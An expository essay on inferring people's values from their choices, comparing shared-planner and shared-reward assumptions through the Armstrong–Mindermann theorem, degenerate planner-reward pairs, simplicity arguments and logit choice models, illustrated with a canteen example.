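# Different values or different rationality: shared-planner and shared-reward assumptions when inferring the values of a population

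## Two readings of differences between people

Economists, psychologists and machine learning researchers often try to infer what people want from what they do. An economist studies purchases to judge whether a new tax would leave households better or worse off. An engineer studies the roads drivers take so that a navigation service can suggest better ones. This is hard even with one person, because a choice can be a mistake rather than a sign of what the person wants. With many people, the observer also has to explain why people who face the same options choose differently. They may want different things and go about getting them in much the same way, or they may all want the same thing and some may be better at getting it.

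### Policy, reward, planner and environment

We need four terms to state these two readings exactly. A person's *environment* is the set of actions available to them, which a budget or a short menu may limit, and the consequences of those actions. A *policy*, written π, specifies what the person does, or how likely they are to take each action, in every situation under consideration. A *reward*, R, is a function that represents the person's values by giving the value they place on each outcome or action. The *planner*, p, is the rule that turns a reward into a policy.

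Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, wrote the relation as

p(R) = π

and put into the planner everything that bears on how well or badly a person pursues what they want: skill, noise, haste, bias. They call a planner and a reward *compatible* with a policy when the planner, applied to the reward, yields exactly that policy. An observer with unlimited data of this kind learns π and nothing more, which leaves one known quantity and two unknown ones. With no limit on what the planner may be, they proved, every reward is compatible with every policy. So anyone who infers values from behaviour has already assumed something about planners, whether or not they mention it.

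Armstrong and Mindermann hold the environment fixed and leave it out of the formula. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) include it in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, so their planner takes a description of the environment and a reward and returns a policy. If one shopper cannot afford what another buys, their policies differ, although their values and ways of deciding may be identical. In an essay on the effects of having the wrong model of a person, Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who overestimates what someone is able to do may conclude that the person strongly values not doing it. The comparison therefore has to be between people in the same environment.

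Take n such people, with policies π₁, …, πₙ. In full generality each has their own planner and their own reward, so that pᵢ(Rᵢ) = πᵢ. The two readings each remove one source of variation:

- Shared-planner assumption: p(Rᵢ) = πᵢ for every person i. There is one planner p and there are n rewards R₁, …, Rₙ.
- Shared-reward assumption: pᵢ(R) = πᵢ for every person i. There is one reward R and there are n planners p₁, …, pₙ.

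Neither reading is likely to hold exactly in a real group, where people surely differ in both respects. Both are limiting cases, but researchers use them, often without saying so. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), the usual methods, given several experts, fit a separate reward to each by default. These methods apply the same model of decision-making to every expert, so in effect they assume a shared planner. The paper instead gives all the experts one reward and lets them differ in their discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

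*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent paper that assumes a shared reward. Its demonstrators all fall short of one true reward because of limited skill, limited resources or corrupted data. The researcher sets an upper bound on each demonstrator's shortfall, and the method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every bound. Adding a demonstrator can therefore narrow the set of possible rewards but never widen it. This makes a shared reward attractive, because evidence about one person's values is evidence about everyone's. But the bounds come from the researcher rather than the demonstrations, and if one is too tight, the method excludes the true reward.

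### Inferring a reward from choices

These methods are called *inverse reinforcement learning*. They infer a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy that earns a lot of it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Copying the observed policy directly is an alternative, but it reproduces people's mistakes and may give little guidance in an environment where nobody has yet acted.

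To get from a policy back to a reward, the observer needs a planner to run in reverse. The standard choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(a′)),

where the sum runs over all available options a′. V(a) is the reward of option a plus, in a problem with several steps, whatever reward the person can expect afterwards. The *rationality parameter* β measures how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. With only two options, A and B, and a reward gap Δ = R(A) − R(B), the formula reduces to

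ln[P(A) / P(B)] = β × Δ.

The observer can measure the left side. The right side is a product, and the value of a product does not reveal its factors.

The formula also does not establish that the randomness is error. Economists use the same formula, which they call the multinomial logit model. Rawat and Rust explain that people in this model choose optimally, and that the apparent noise consists of passing tastes that the observer cannot see.

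The two-option formula is also standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that practitioners typically fix one β for all raters and comparisons, and so treat every departure from reward as uniform noise. The usual procedure also fits a single reward, so it combines the shared-planner and shared-reward assumptions and can explain disagreement between raters only as chance.

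### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben eat at the same canteen, which offers two dishes, A and B, at the same price. Over many days, Ana picks A 90% of the time and Ben picks it 60% of the time. Ana's log-odds of picking A are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197, and Ben's are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

Under a shared planner with β = 1, the log-odds equal the reward gaps, so Ana likes A better than B by 2.197 units and Ben by only 0.405. Under a shared reward, both have Ana's gap of 2.197. If Ana's β stays at 1, Ben's must be 0.405 / 2.197, or about 0.18. In this reading, Ben likes A just as much as Ana does but chooses it far less reliably.

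| Assumption | Ana's reward gap | Ana's β | Ben's reward gap | Ben's β | Ben picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared planner | 2.197 | 1 | 0.405 | 1 | 60% |
| Shared reward | 2.197 | 1 | 2.197 | 0.18 | 60% |

Both readings fit the choices exactly, and even a thousand more lunches from the same menu would not distinguish them. Using Ana's gap as the shared one is a convention. Giving both people Ben's gap of 0.405, with a β of 5.4 for Ana and 1 for Ben, would fit equally well. Under a shared reward, the choices determine only the ratio of the two βs, with Ana's about 5.4 times Ben's.

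In both rows Ben likes A better, so a helper who orders his lunch would order A either way, but other decisions depend on how much better he likes it. Ben picks B on 40% of days. He loses an average of 0.16 units a day by doing so under the shared planner, and 0.88 under the shared reward. A daily reminder that worked perfectly but caused him 0.3 units of annoyance would therefore leave him worse off under the shared planner and better off under the shared reward. The helper's order can also change. If the canteen adds a dessert to dish B that is worth 1 unit to Ben, the helper should order B under the shared planner, where the gap was 0.405, but still order A under the shared reward, where it was 2.197.

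### When noise is not enough

If Ben instead picks B 70% of the time, his log-odds for A become ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847. The shared-planner reading still fits, with Ben preferring B by 0.847 units, Ana preferring A, and both deciding in the same way.

Under the shared-reward reading, added noise cannot explain the change. With a common gap of 2.197 in favour of A, lowering Ben's β from 1 to 0 only reduces his share of A from 90% to 50%. Reaching 30% would take a β of about −0.39, which would mean that he tends to choose what he likes less. An observer who wants to keep the shared reward must therefore give Ben a systematic error, one that pushes his choices in the same direction every day. For example, he might wrongly believe that dish A contains an ingredient that makes him ill. If he otherwise chooses as reliably as Ana, this belief has to lower the apparent value of A by about 3.04 units.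 If his β is 0.5, it has to lower it by about 3.89. His choices do not show which of these is right, or even that the error is his, since B could be the better dish for both of them and Ana could have the false belief.

Errors of this kind are common, and the Boltzmann planner models them poorly. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who takes the same needlessly long route four days in a row. If the observer already knows that the commuter wants the shortest route, the standard model still predicts that route on the fifth day, with high confidence, because it treats each day's choice as independent. If the observer does not know what the commuter wants, they will naturally infer that the commuter likes the long route. Rohin Shah made the general point in an interview with Daniel Filan that an observer using a Boltzmann model will conclude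 that people wanted whatever they regularly get wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting β to the person is useful, but that a Boltzmann model with a fitted β still cannot always capture systematic bias.

A richer planner can reverse the inferred ranking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who eats at a doughnut chain twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. An observer who allows only for noise infers a preference for doughnuts. The paper's model also allows for temptation, the extra pull of a treat close at hand, and assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe. That probability is not much above even and depends on the observer's prior probability of heavy noise, but it shows that the more frequent choice need not be the preferred one.

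### Where false beliefs belong

The formula p(R) = π has only a planner p and a reward R, so a person's false beliefs become part of the planner unless the researcher models beliefs separately. Ben's belief about the ingredient is not one of his values, so it goes into the planner, even though he may reason perfectly well from bad information. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs alongside forgetfulness and limited planning as sources of systematic error.

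Some researchers model beliefs separately from preferences. Evans and colleagues give each simulated agent its own probabilities for how the world might be, and infer these together with its preferences. The economic models that Rawat and Rust survey also separate the two, though economists often assume, for simplicity, that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. When the reward is clear, researchers can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers took winning the game as the server's reward and inferred what servers believe about their chances with each direction of serve.

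Steinhardt and Evans show that an observer who ignores people's beliefs can misread their preferences. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that does not work may think it works, have picked up the wrong packet, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about their preferences. A difference in information alone can therefore make a group violate the shared-planner assumption, for example when only some members have read the drug's label. If a researcher models beliefs separately, the rest of the planner might turn out to be the same for everyone.

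### What each mistake costs

An observer who wrongly assumes a shared planner mistakes people's errors for their values. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student clearly didn't want to miss it, but an observer whose planner doesn't allow for such misjudgements can't tell this student from one who wanted to finish even later. Steinhardt and Evans calculated what a model would infer in a similar case, in which Alice has nine days for a tedious but worthwhile task and leaves it to the last day. By the sixth day of waiting, a model that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that also allows for procrastination never assigns this a high probability. If Alice belongs to a mostly punctual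 population and the observer assumes that everyone has the punctual planner, the observer will record her procrastination as a difference in values.

An observer who wrongly assumes that people share a reward will treat differences in values as errors, and may try to correct people who have made no mistake. The method of Horter and colleagues illustrates this risk. They assume that true preferences lie behind biased choices, use a language model to estimate how likely each rating is to reflect a bias, and give suspect ratings less weight. This is reasonable in their experiments, where they build each pair from one sound answer and one that shows a known bias, such as a fallacy about probability. But when raters differ in taste, there is no sound answer. If the judging model mistook an unusual taste for a bias, the method would give less weight to the ratings of people who hold it.

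Ben picks dish B 70% of the time, and a helper who orders for him must decide whether he likes it or picks it in error. For both mistakes the helper could make, the table gives a rough estimate of Ben's average loss per lunch, compared with always getting the dish that is better for him.

| What is true of Ben | Helper always orders A | Helper always orders B | Ben chooses for himself |
|---|---|---|---|
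| He prefers B by 0.847 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.25 |
| He prefers A by 2.197 but errs | 0 | 2.20 | 1.54 |

Help based on the wrong reading leaves Ben worse off than no help, whichever reading is wrong. Wrongly ordering B causes the larger loss here only because the example gives Ben Ana's strong liking for A; with other numbers, wrongly ordering A could be worse. On these numbers, a helper who wants to keep Ben's expected loss low should order A if they give the shared-reward reading more than about a 28% chance, even though Ben usually picks B. That threshold assumes that a unit of reward means the same for Ben in both rows, which his choices do not establish.

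## Why unrestricted models always allow both readings

Adding more data to the small canteen example would not settle which reading is right unless the observer first limits which planners are allowed. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows this for one person, and the same is true of a group, under either reading.

### The theorem for one person

Suppose the observer already knows a person's whole policy π. The theorem has two parts:

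- For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
- For every planner p, and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward R with p(R) = π.

The first part holds because one planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the *indifferent planner*, returns π for every reward, including R. The second part is true by definition, since a planner can produce π only if it returns π for some reward. Armstrong and Mindermann state the theorem for policies that fix a single action in each situation, but the proof also works for policies that assign probabilities to actions, like Ana's 90%.

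The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, but it means an observer can learn very little about someone's reward from behaviour alone. If Ben picks dish B on 70% of days, he may love A, love B, or care only about the colour of the tray, because each of these rewards produces that behaviour under some planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's principle that statements about what is never imply, on their own, statements about what ought to be. They also express it in terms of probability, since the likelihood of a policy given a reward depends on an average over all planners, weighted by how probable each planner is. Until the observer supplies those weights, the behaviour is not evidence for any reward over another.

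### The theorem for a population

The result below is derived from their theorem but does not appear in their paper. Suppose n people are in the same environment, with policies π₁, …, πₙ.

- Choose any reward R and give each person the indifferent planner for their own policy. Then pᵢ(R) = πᵢ for everyone, so any reward at all can be the common one.
- Choose any planner p that can produce all n policies. By the second part of the theorem, each person has a reward Rᵢ with p(Rᵢ) = πᵢ, so any such planner can be the common one.
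- Suppose that everyone shares both p and R. A planner is a function, so p(R) is a single policy. As soon as two people have different policies, no shared p and R can fit them both.

Not every common planner meets the condition. Armstrong and Mindermann keep rewards between −1 and 1, so the rewards of two dishes can differ by at most 2. A Boltzmann planner with β = 1 can then choose A at most e² / (1 + e²), or about 88%, of the time, so it cannot produce Ana's 90%. Raising β to 1.1 is enough to reach 90%.

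If the observer does not restrict the common planner, the shared-planner assumption allows even more. The observer can choose any n rewards, as long as people who act differently get different ones, and define the planner as a lookup table that returns π₁ for R₁, π₂ for R₂ and so on, with arbitrary outputs for other rewards. This is a legitimate planner, everyone shares it, and it fits every policy exactly. The observer can decide that Ana detests dish A and Ben adores it, and some common planner will fit their behaviour. On its own, the shared-planner assumption implies only that people who act differently want different things.

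Two people cannot share both a planner and a reward if their policies differ, but people with the same policy can still make different individual choices. For example, two raters who disagree about one pair of language model answers may still have the same policy, if each would prefer the first answer 60% of the time.

### Degenerate pairs

The planners in these proofs matter, even though nobody thinks that people are lookup tables, because an algorithm that searches for any pair that fits may well return one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate pairs*, which reproduce a policy exactly but contain no useful information about what the person wants. The pairs use the indifferent planner and the *greedy planner*, which picks whatever action has the highest immediate reward. Each pair extends naturally to a group.

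| Description of the group | Planner | Reward | What people share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone does exactly what they want | Greedy | For each person, 1 for the action they take and 0 for any other | Planner |
| Everyone does the opposite of what they want | Greedy in reverse: picks the lowest reward | For each person, −1 for the action they take and 0 for any other | Planner |
| Nobody wants anything | For each person, the indifferent planner | 0 for everything | Reward |

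So each assumption has a trivial solution. Under a shared planner, the observer can say that everyone is a perfect maximiser whose only value is doing what they actually do. Under a shared reward, the observer can say that nobody has any values and people differ only in their habits.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both like dish A. Ana therefore always takes it, but Ben always takes dish B because he wrongly believes that A would make him ill. A helper who accepts the table's first row will keep bringing Ben dish B. A helper who accepts the last row will think all dishes are equally good. A helper who accepts the middle row will bring Ben dish A, which happens to be right, but will also take dish A away from Ana.

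### Reversing every sign

The middle row is a special case of a more general problem. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to a reward R as p would respond to −R, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p(R) = π, then −p(−R) = π as well. Any pair that fits a policy therefore has a counterpart that fits equally well, in which the person wants the exact opposite and reliably pursues the opposite of what they want.

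Neither assumption about a group rules out the twin. If a shared p with individual Rᵢ fits the group's behaviour, a shared −p with individual −Rᵢ fits it equally well. Likewise, a shared R with individual pᵢ can be replaced by −R and −pᵢ. In the canteen example, reversing a Boltzmann planner changes the sign of β. With β = −1 for both people, and gaps of −2.197 for Ana and −0.405 for Ben, the formula still predicts that Ana chooses A 90% of the time and Ben 60%, although both now prefer B.

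Sharing a planner or a reward does reduce the number of twins. If each of n people could be reversed separately, there would be 2ⁿ combinations of signs to consider. If the only candidates are a common planner and its reverse, or a common reward and its negative, there are two. An observer who somehow learned the right sign for Ana would then also know it for Ben.

Opposite rewards can produce the same action in ordinary situations, even though a person who systematically pursues the opposite of what they want sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, and Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may be trying to seduce him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning hand. The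 two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this situation, and calling is sensible under both.

### How much a helper can lose

*Regret* is how much less reward a helper gets than one who knew from the start what the person wanted. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a closely related problem, in which an agent sees only a reward signal that faulty sensors may have distorted. It proves that if any distortion is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any agent could have.

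The proof pairs each reward R, with values between 0 and 1, with its mirror image 1 − R. Suitable distortions make the two look identical to the agent, so it behaves the same under both. If the agent collects a total of G under R over t steps, where the best possible total is M and the worst is m, its regret is M − G. Under the mirror image it collects t − G, and the best possible total is t − m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be (M − m)/2 or more. The last step is to choose the environment and reward that make M − m largest.

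Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to human behaviour, treating the planner as the distortion. Suppose a helper knows only that Ben prefers one dish by 2 units, but not which one. If the helper always orders A, or always orders B, Ben could lose 2 units at every lunch. If the helper tosses a coin, Ben loses 1 unit on average, whichever dish he prefers. This is half the maximum loss, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss.

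A peer reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann thought that the bound had taken little work to transfer and that the paper's real novelty was its argument about simplicity. That seems fair. The bound concerns only the worst case, in which every reward and every planner is still possible, so it does not predict that helpers will do badly with real people. But when people in a group share a planner or a reward, a mistaken sign applies to everyone at once, so the losses do not average out.

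### Why more environments do not help

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to all of them does not change which action is best. More data can remove other ambiguity. If the observer knows that a person always acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments can rule out the wrong rewards. New environments do not remove ambiguity about an unrestricted planner, because it can return anything in the entries they add to the person's policy. The indifferent planner for the longer policy fits just as well as the old one fitted the shorter policy.

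Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, describes a person bidding for chocolate in an auction whose rules make it best to bid one's true valuation. Before each bid the auctioneer mentions a random number, and the bid moves towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring and regard it as a bias, but someone who enjoyed naming prices close to numbers they had just heard would bid in the same way. The auctioneer also describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". A person who bids more for milk may prefer it, may prefer dark but be swayed by the nicer word, or may enjoy chocolate more when someone calls it sweet. Combining the two explanations of the anchoring with the three explanations of the higher bids for milk gives six planner-reward pairs that all produce the same policy.

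A natural next experiment is to let the bidder choose the number. Someone who enjoys matching numbers should pick a low one, whereas someone with the bias might choose at random or name the price they already meant to bid. But if the bidder names that price, the observer can still call them fully rational by adding a reward for naming one's own valuation when asked. Armstrong argues that this added reward looks contrived only to someone who already assumes a good deal about people, for instance that they want money, are fairly efficient at getting it, and either regard the announced number as irrelevant or know how to correct for it.

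Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a similar result for an observer who sees a user's actions but not the outcomes. The user chooses repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and learns from the outcomes they perceive. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v, so an option with a true success rate of μ appears to have a rate of uμ + v(1 − μ). With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, options that succeed 80% and 50% of the time appear to succeed 78% and 60% of the time. The user then acts exactly like an unbiased user in a world where 78% and 60% are the true rates.

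They also found a case in which intervening helps. An observer can test for confirmation bias, the tendency to dismiss failures of an option one already trusts, by making that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will abandon the option, while a biased one will probably keep choosing it. But the researchers had specified the form of the bias in advance, and the test can fail completely for a different bias. For example, it can't distinguish a user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure from an unbiased user, because both see the same thing during a run of failures.

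Even an observer who assumes that everyone is perfectly rational cannot tell from choices alone which environments are good for people. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, showed this for economics, where that assumption is common. A rational person's choice reveals which available option is best for them, but not how they feel about being offered those options, because that feeling is there whichever one they pick. For example, two people may both share their money whenever they can, but one is glad of the opportunity, while the other shares only to avoid guilt and would be happier if no opportunity arose. Letting people choose their own options does not always reveal the feeling either. Someone might be happier with no sweets in the house but never throw them out, because that would feel like admitting weakness. So people with the same planner can make the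 same choices and still differ in what is good for them.

### Is the sensible pair the simplest?

When too many explanations fit the data, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument that simplicity does not rescue inference from behaviour begins with a proof:

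1. Anyone who has a pair that fits π can get π by applying the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π.
2. A few more lines of code turn a program for π into any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore longer than the shortest pair that fits by at most some constant c.

The proof applies to programming languages in which these conversions are short, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *c-reasonable*. It needs some such restriction because one could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that excludes it. In a c-reasonable language the sign flip is also short, so a sensible pair and its negative are about equally simple.

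They consider some other measures of complexity and expect them to fail as well. Counting a program's running time does not rule out the indifferent planner with zero reward, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a new pair could meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in half of the possible situations and the "do what was done" reward in the other half.

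The proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, not that simplicity favours them. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a pair's probability, so if c were 50 bits, a degenerate pair could start out 10¹⁵ times less probable than the shortest one. To conclude that simplicity misleads the observer, one also has to show that the sensible pair is much longer than the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and give informal arguments for it. A sensible pair would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation, including why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so any particular judgement seems to require information that the policy does not contain.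 Nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting values from behaviour, despite thousands of years of thought about human rationality. A reviewer objected that a draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper relied on a strong assumption of this kind without justifying it, but found their explanation convincing.

The argument may prove too much, because similar reasoning would seem to show that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, which few physicists would accept. Physicists also divide what they observe into two parts, laws and initial conditions. The laws applied to the initial conditions give the history of the universe, much as a planner applied to a reward gives a policy. This division has degenerate versions too. The universe might begin empty, with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, or the initial conditions might already contain the whole history, with a law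 that does nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest description of the history, for the same reason that the degenerate planner-reward pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest description of the policy.

This objection also exposes a gap in the argument for the conjecture. Human behaviour is enormously complex, so the sensible pair may be just as complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. In that case, the shortest way to write "do what Ben does" would be to run Ben's real planner on Ben's real reward. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus a little extra code, so a search for the shortest program would find the sensible pair first.

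One reply is that values and biases together contain more information than behaviour does. In the auction described by Armstrong, an observer who knows every bid still needs about 2.6 bits to pick out the true pair from the six. For a real person, the missing information would be how far they fall short of getting what they want in every situation. The sensible pair includes this information, while the degenerate pairs have only a constant in its place. So the sensible pair must be longer, unless some short program can compute the shortfalls from the policy. This argument shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the matter, since a short program can have a very long output. Nobody has found such a program, but this is only modest evidence against it, because nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour either.

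Another reply is that separating laws from initial conditions, or planner from reward, is not required for prediction but matters for questions about what would happen if things were different. Laws of nature probably stay the same whatever the initial conditions, so there is a real division for a search to find. But it would be surprising if people had a reward stored in their heads that drove everything they did. If they do not, there may be many divisions of similar length, and no reason to expect the shortest to be the sensible one. This reply seems stronger, though it depends on a claim about psychology that does not follow from the mathematics. It also casts doubt on whether there is a uniquely correct pair of planner and reward.

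The sign flip remains a problem on any of these views. A search for the shortest program would favor the twin with fewer minus signs, but which twin that is may depend only on whether the language expresses rewards as benefits or as costs.

### Describing many people at once

Preferring the simplest description seems more likely to rule out the degenerate pairs for a group than for one person. If everyone decides in the same way, one description of their shared planner is enough, and each further person adds only a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann did not compare descriptions of groups, but their method extends to them. Suppose that 50 people share a planner that takes 1,000 symbols to describe, that each person's reward takes 100, and that there is no shorter way to describe what they do. One planner and 50 rewards take 6,000 symbols. A single person's policy takes 1,100, so 50 policies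 written separately take 55,000. The degenerate pairs, which consist of little more than these policies, therefore look much more complex than the sensible description.

| Description of 50 people | Each planner and reward written out separately | Repeated code written only once |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, 50 ordinary rewards | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| The same with every sign reversed | Just over 6,000 | Just over 6,000 |
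| Greedy planner, 50 "do what was done" rewards | Over 55,000 | Just over 6,000 |
| Zero reward, 50 indifferent planners | Over 55,000 | Just over 6,000 |

The advantage vanishes if a program can reuse its own code, as the shortest program for a list can. Such a program includes the 1,000 symbols once, generates all 50 policies from them, and converts the policies into degenerate pairs with a loop that takes no more code for 50 people than for two.

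Preferring the simpler description does not settle which reading is right either. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a 2017 essay with an early version of the argument, points out that we can move complexity from the planner to the reward, or back, by adding only a fixed amount to the description's length. The same is true of a group. We can turn a shared-planner description, with one planner p and n rewards, into a shared-reward one by replacing each reward Rᵢ with a planner that ignores its input and returns p(Rᵢ), and giving everyone a reward of zero. We can turn a shared-reward description into a shared-planner one by making each person's policy into a "do what was done" reward and giving everyone the greedy planner. The shortest descriptions of the two kinds therefore differ in length by at most a constant, however many people there are.

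The conversion does not have to look degenerate. When Ben picked B on 70% of days, the observer could attribute his difference from Ana to taste or to a systematic error. With 50 people, a list of the ways they differ from Ana is the same length whether the observer labels the differences "tastes" or "errors".

The stricter way of counting, in which planners and rewards may not share code, favours a shared planner in this example because the planner is the long part. If the long part were a reward that everyone held, the same rule would tend to favour a shared reward. The rule can also be evaded if reward functions are unrestricted, because the numbers in a shared reward can encode the 1,000 symbols of the planner, and 50 short planners can each decode them and add one person's tastes. An observer who wants to exclude such encodings has to restrict what rewards and planners may be, and simplicity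 gives no reason to choose one restriction over another.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are premises about what counts as a value or a mistake and cannot be derived from behaviour, however much is observed. People who agree about what someone else wants must already share some of these assumptions. They can be modest, such as "anchoring is a bias" or "people choose what they prefer more often than not". The second is enough to rule out the reversed signs in the canteen.

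Economists reached a similar position earlier. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin call such premises ancillary assumptions and show how much can be inferred from a simple one: that how much a person values money does not depend on how a coin lands. After seeing three heads in a row, a person turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. The chosen bet pays less overall, so the person apparently thinks that tails is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. After another three heads, they prefer a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since they expect tails, they are choosing four oranges over five apples, so they like oranges better. The money bets fit equally well with the person being rational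 and enjoying betting on tails after three heads, but Kőszegi and Rabin prefer the explanation in terms of a mistake because it gives general guidance about choices nobody has yet observed.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses a related strategy, learning how behaviour depends on reward from cases in which the reward is known. Shah and colleagues earlier tried to learn a planner from such cases. In both, the premise that certain rewards are known serves as a normative assumption. Applying the results to new people requires another assumption, that they make decisions in the same way as the people in the original cases.

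Brain data cannot replace such premises on its own, because nothing in a brain labels what its variables represent. For Alice at the poker table, Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs, one that estimates her chances from the cards and one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour. An observer who could read her program would know which reward to give her only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really stood for that. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a machine so simple that its whole program is known. It presses one button until someone outside flips a switch, and then presses another. Its program is the same whether the machine wants the first button pressed and has been overridden, wants the second pressed and has been set free, or wants whichever button the switch currently selects.

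Shared planners and shared rewards are also normative assumptions, but they are weak on their own because a lookup table can serve as everyone's planner and zero as everyone's reward. To learn anything about Ana and Ben, the observer must also assume something about how the planner works, such as how choice probabilities rise with reward or how β may vary between people or situations.

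## Separating taste from noise in statistical choice models

Economists who study how people travel, shop or use health care usually restrict the planners they consider, and many assume Boltzmann choice with one positive β per person. This assumption rules out planners that are lookup tables or that reverse the sign of the reward. It also makes one version of the shared-reward assumption testable, but it does not fully separate taste from noise.

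### Known ratios, unknown sizes

Suppose that the reward of an option is a weighted sum of its features, such as time and cost. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the person's *taste weights*. The log-odds of choosing option a over option b are then

ln[P(a) / P(b)] = βw₁d₁ + βw₂d₂ + …,

where d₁ is the difference between the options in the first feature, d₂ the difference in the second, and so on. By watching choices between many pairs of options, the observer can learn each product βw₁, βw₂. As with the single reward gap in the canteen, a product does not reveal its factors. But dividing one product by another cancels β, so the observer knows the ratios of the weights, though not their size.

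*Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (Hess and Rose, 2012) uses a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. A model that treats everyone alike estimates the product of β and the taste coefficient as −0.0365 per minute for time and −0.0578 per krone for cost. The ratio of the two puts the value of time at 0.63 kroner per minute, or about 38 kroner per hour, whatever β is.

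When money is one of the features, the ratios of the weights are enough for many decisions. In the canteen, a reminder that annoyed Ben by 0.3 units was worth having under only one of the two readings. If the dishes' prices had varied, the observer could have expressed Ben's liking for dish A in money, and the amount would have been the same under both readings. If the noise is error, his average loss from picking B would also have been the same in money. An observer who also knew what Ben would pay to avoid the annoyance could decide about the reminder without knowing β. But to weigh Ben's interests against Ana's, the observer would still need to know how much a given sum matters to him compared with her.

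### A prediction that can fail

If everyone has the same reward and only β differs, the ratio of Ben's log-odds to Ana's must be the same for every pair of dishes. Ana picks A over B 90% of the time and Ben does so 60% of the time, so the ratio is about 0.18. Suppose the canteen adds a dish C, and Ana picks B over C 73% of the time. Her log-odds are 0.995, so Ben's should be about 0.18, and he should pick B over C about 55% of the time.

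If he does so 80% of the time, his log-odds are 1.386 and his β would have to be 1.39 for this pair but 0.18 for the other. No single β fits both, so this version of the shared-reward assumption fails. The shared-planner assumption can fit both pairs with β = 1 if Ben likes A slightly better than B and likes both much better than C.

A shared reward can still explain the choices if the planner allows more kinds of error. Ben might have a β of 1.39 and a false belief that lowers the apparent value of A by about 1.9 units. Or he might find A and B harder to compare than B and C, so that his β varies with the pair. The test is therefore a joint test of a shared reward and a particular model of error.

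The shared-planner assumption cannot fail in the same way, because the observer can always multiply each person's weights by that person's β, set every β to 1, and predict exactly the same choices. Some data would count against Boltzmann choice itself, but they would count against both readings. For example, Boltzmann choice predicts that Ana will pick A over C about 96% of the time, because her log-odds for the two smaller steps must add up.

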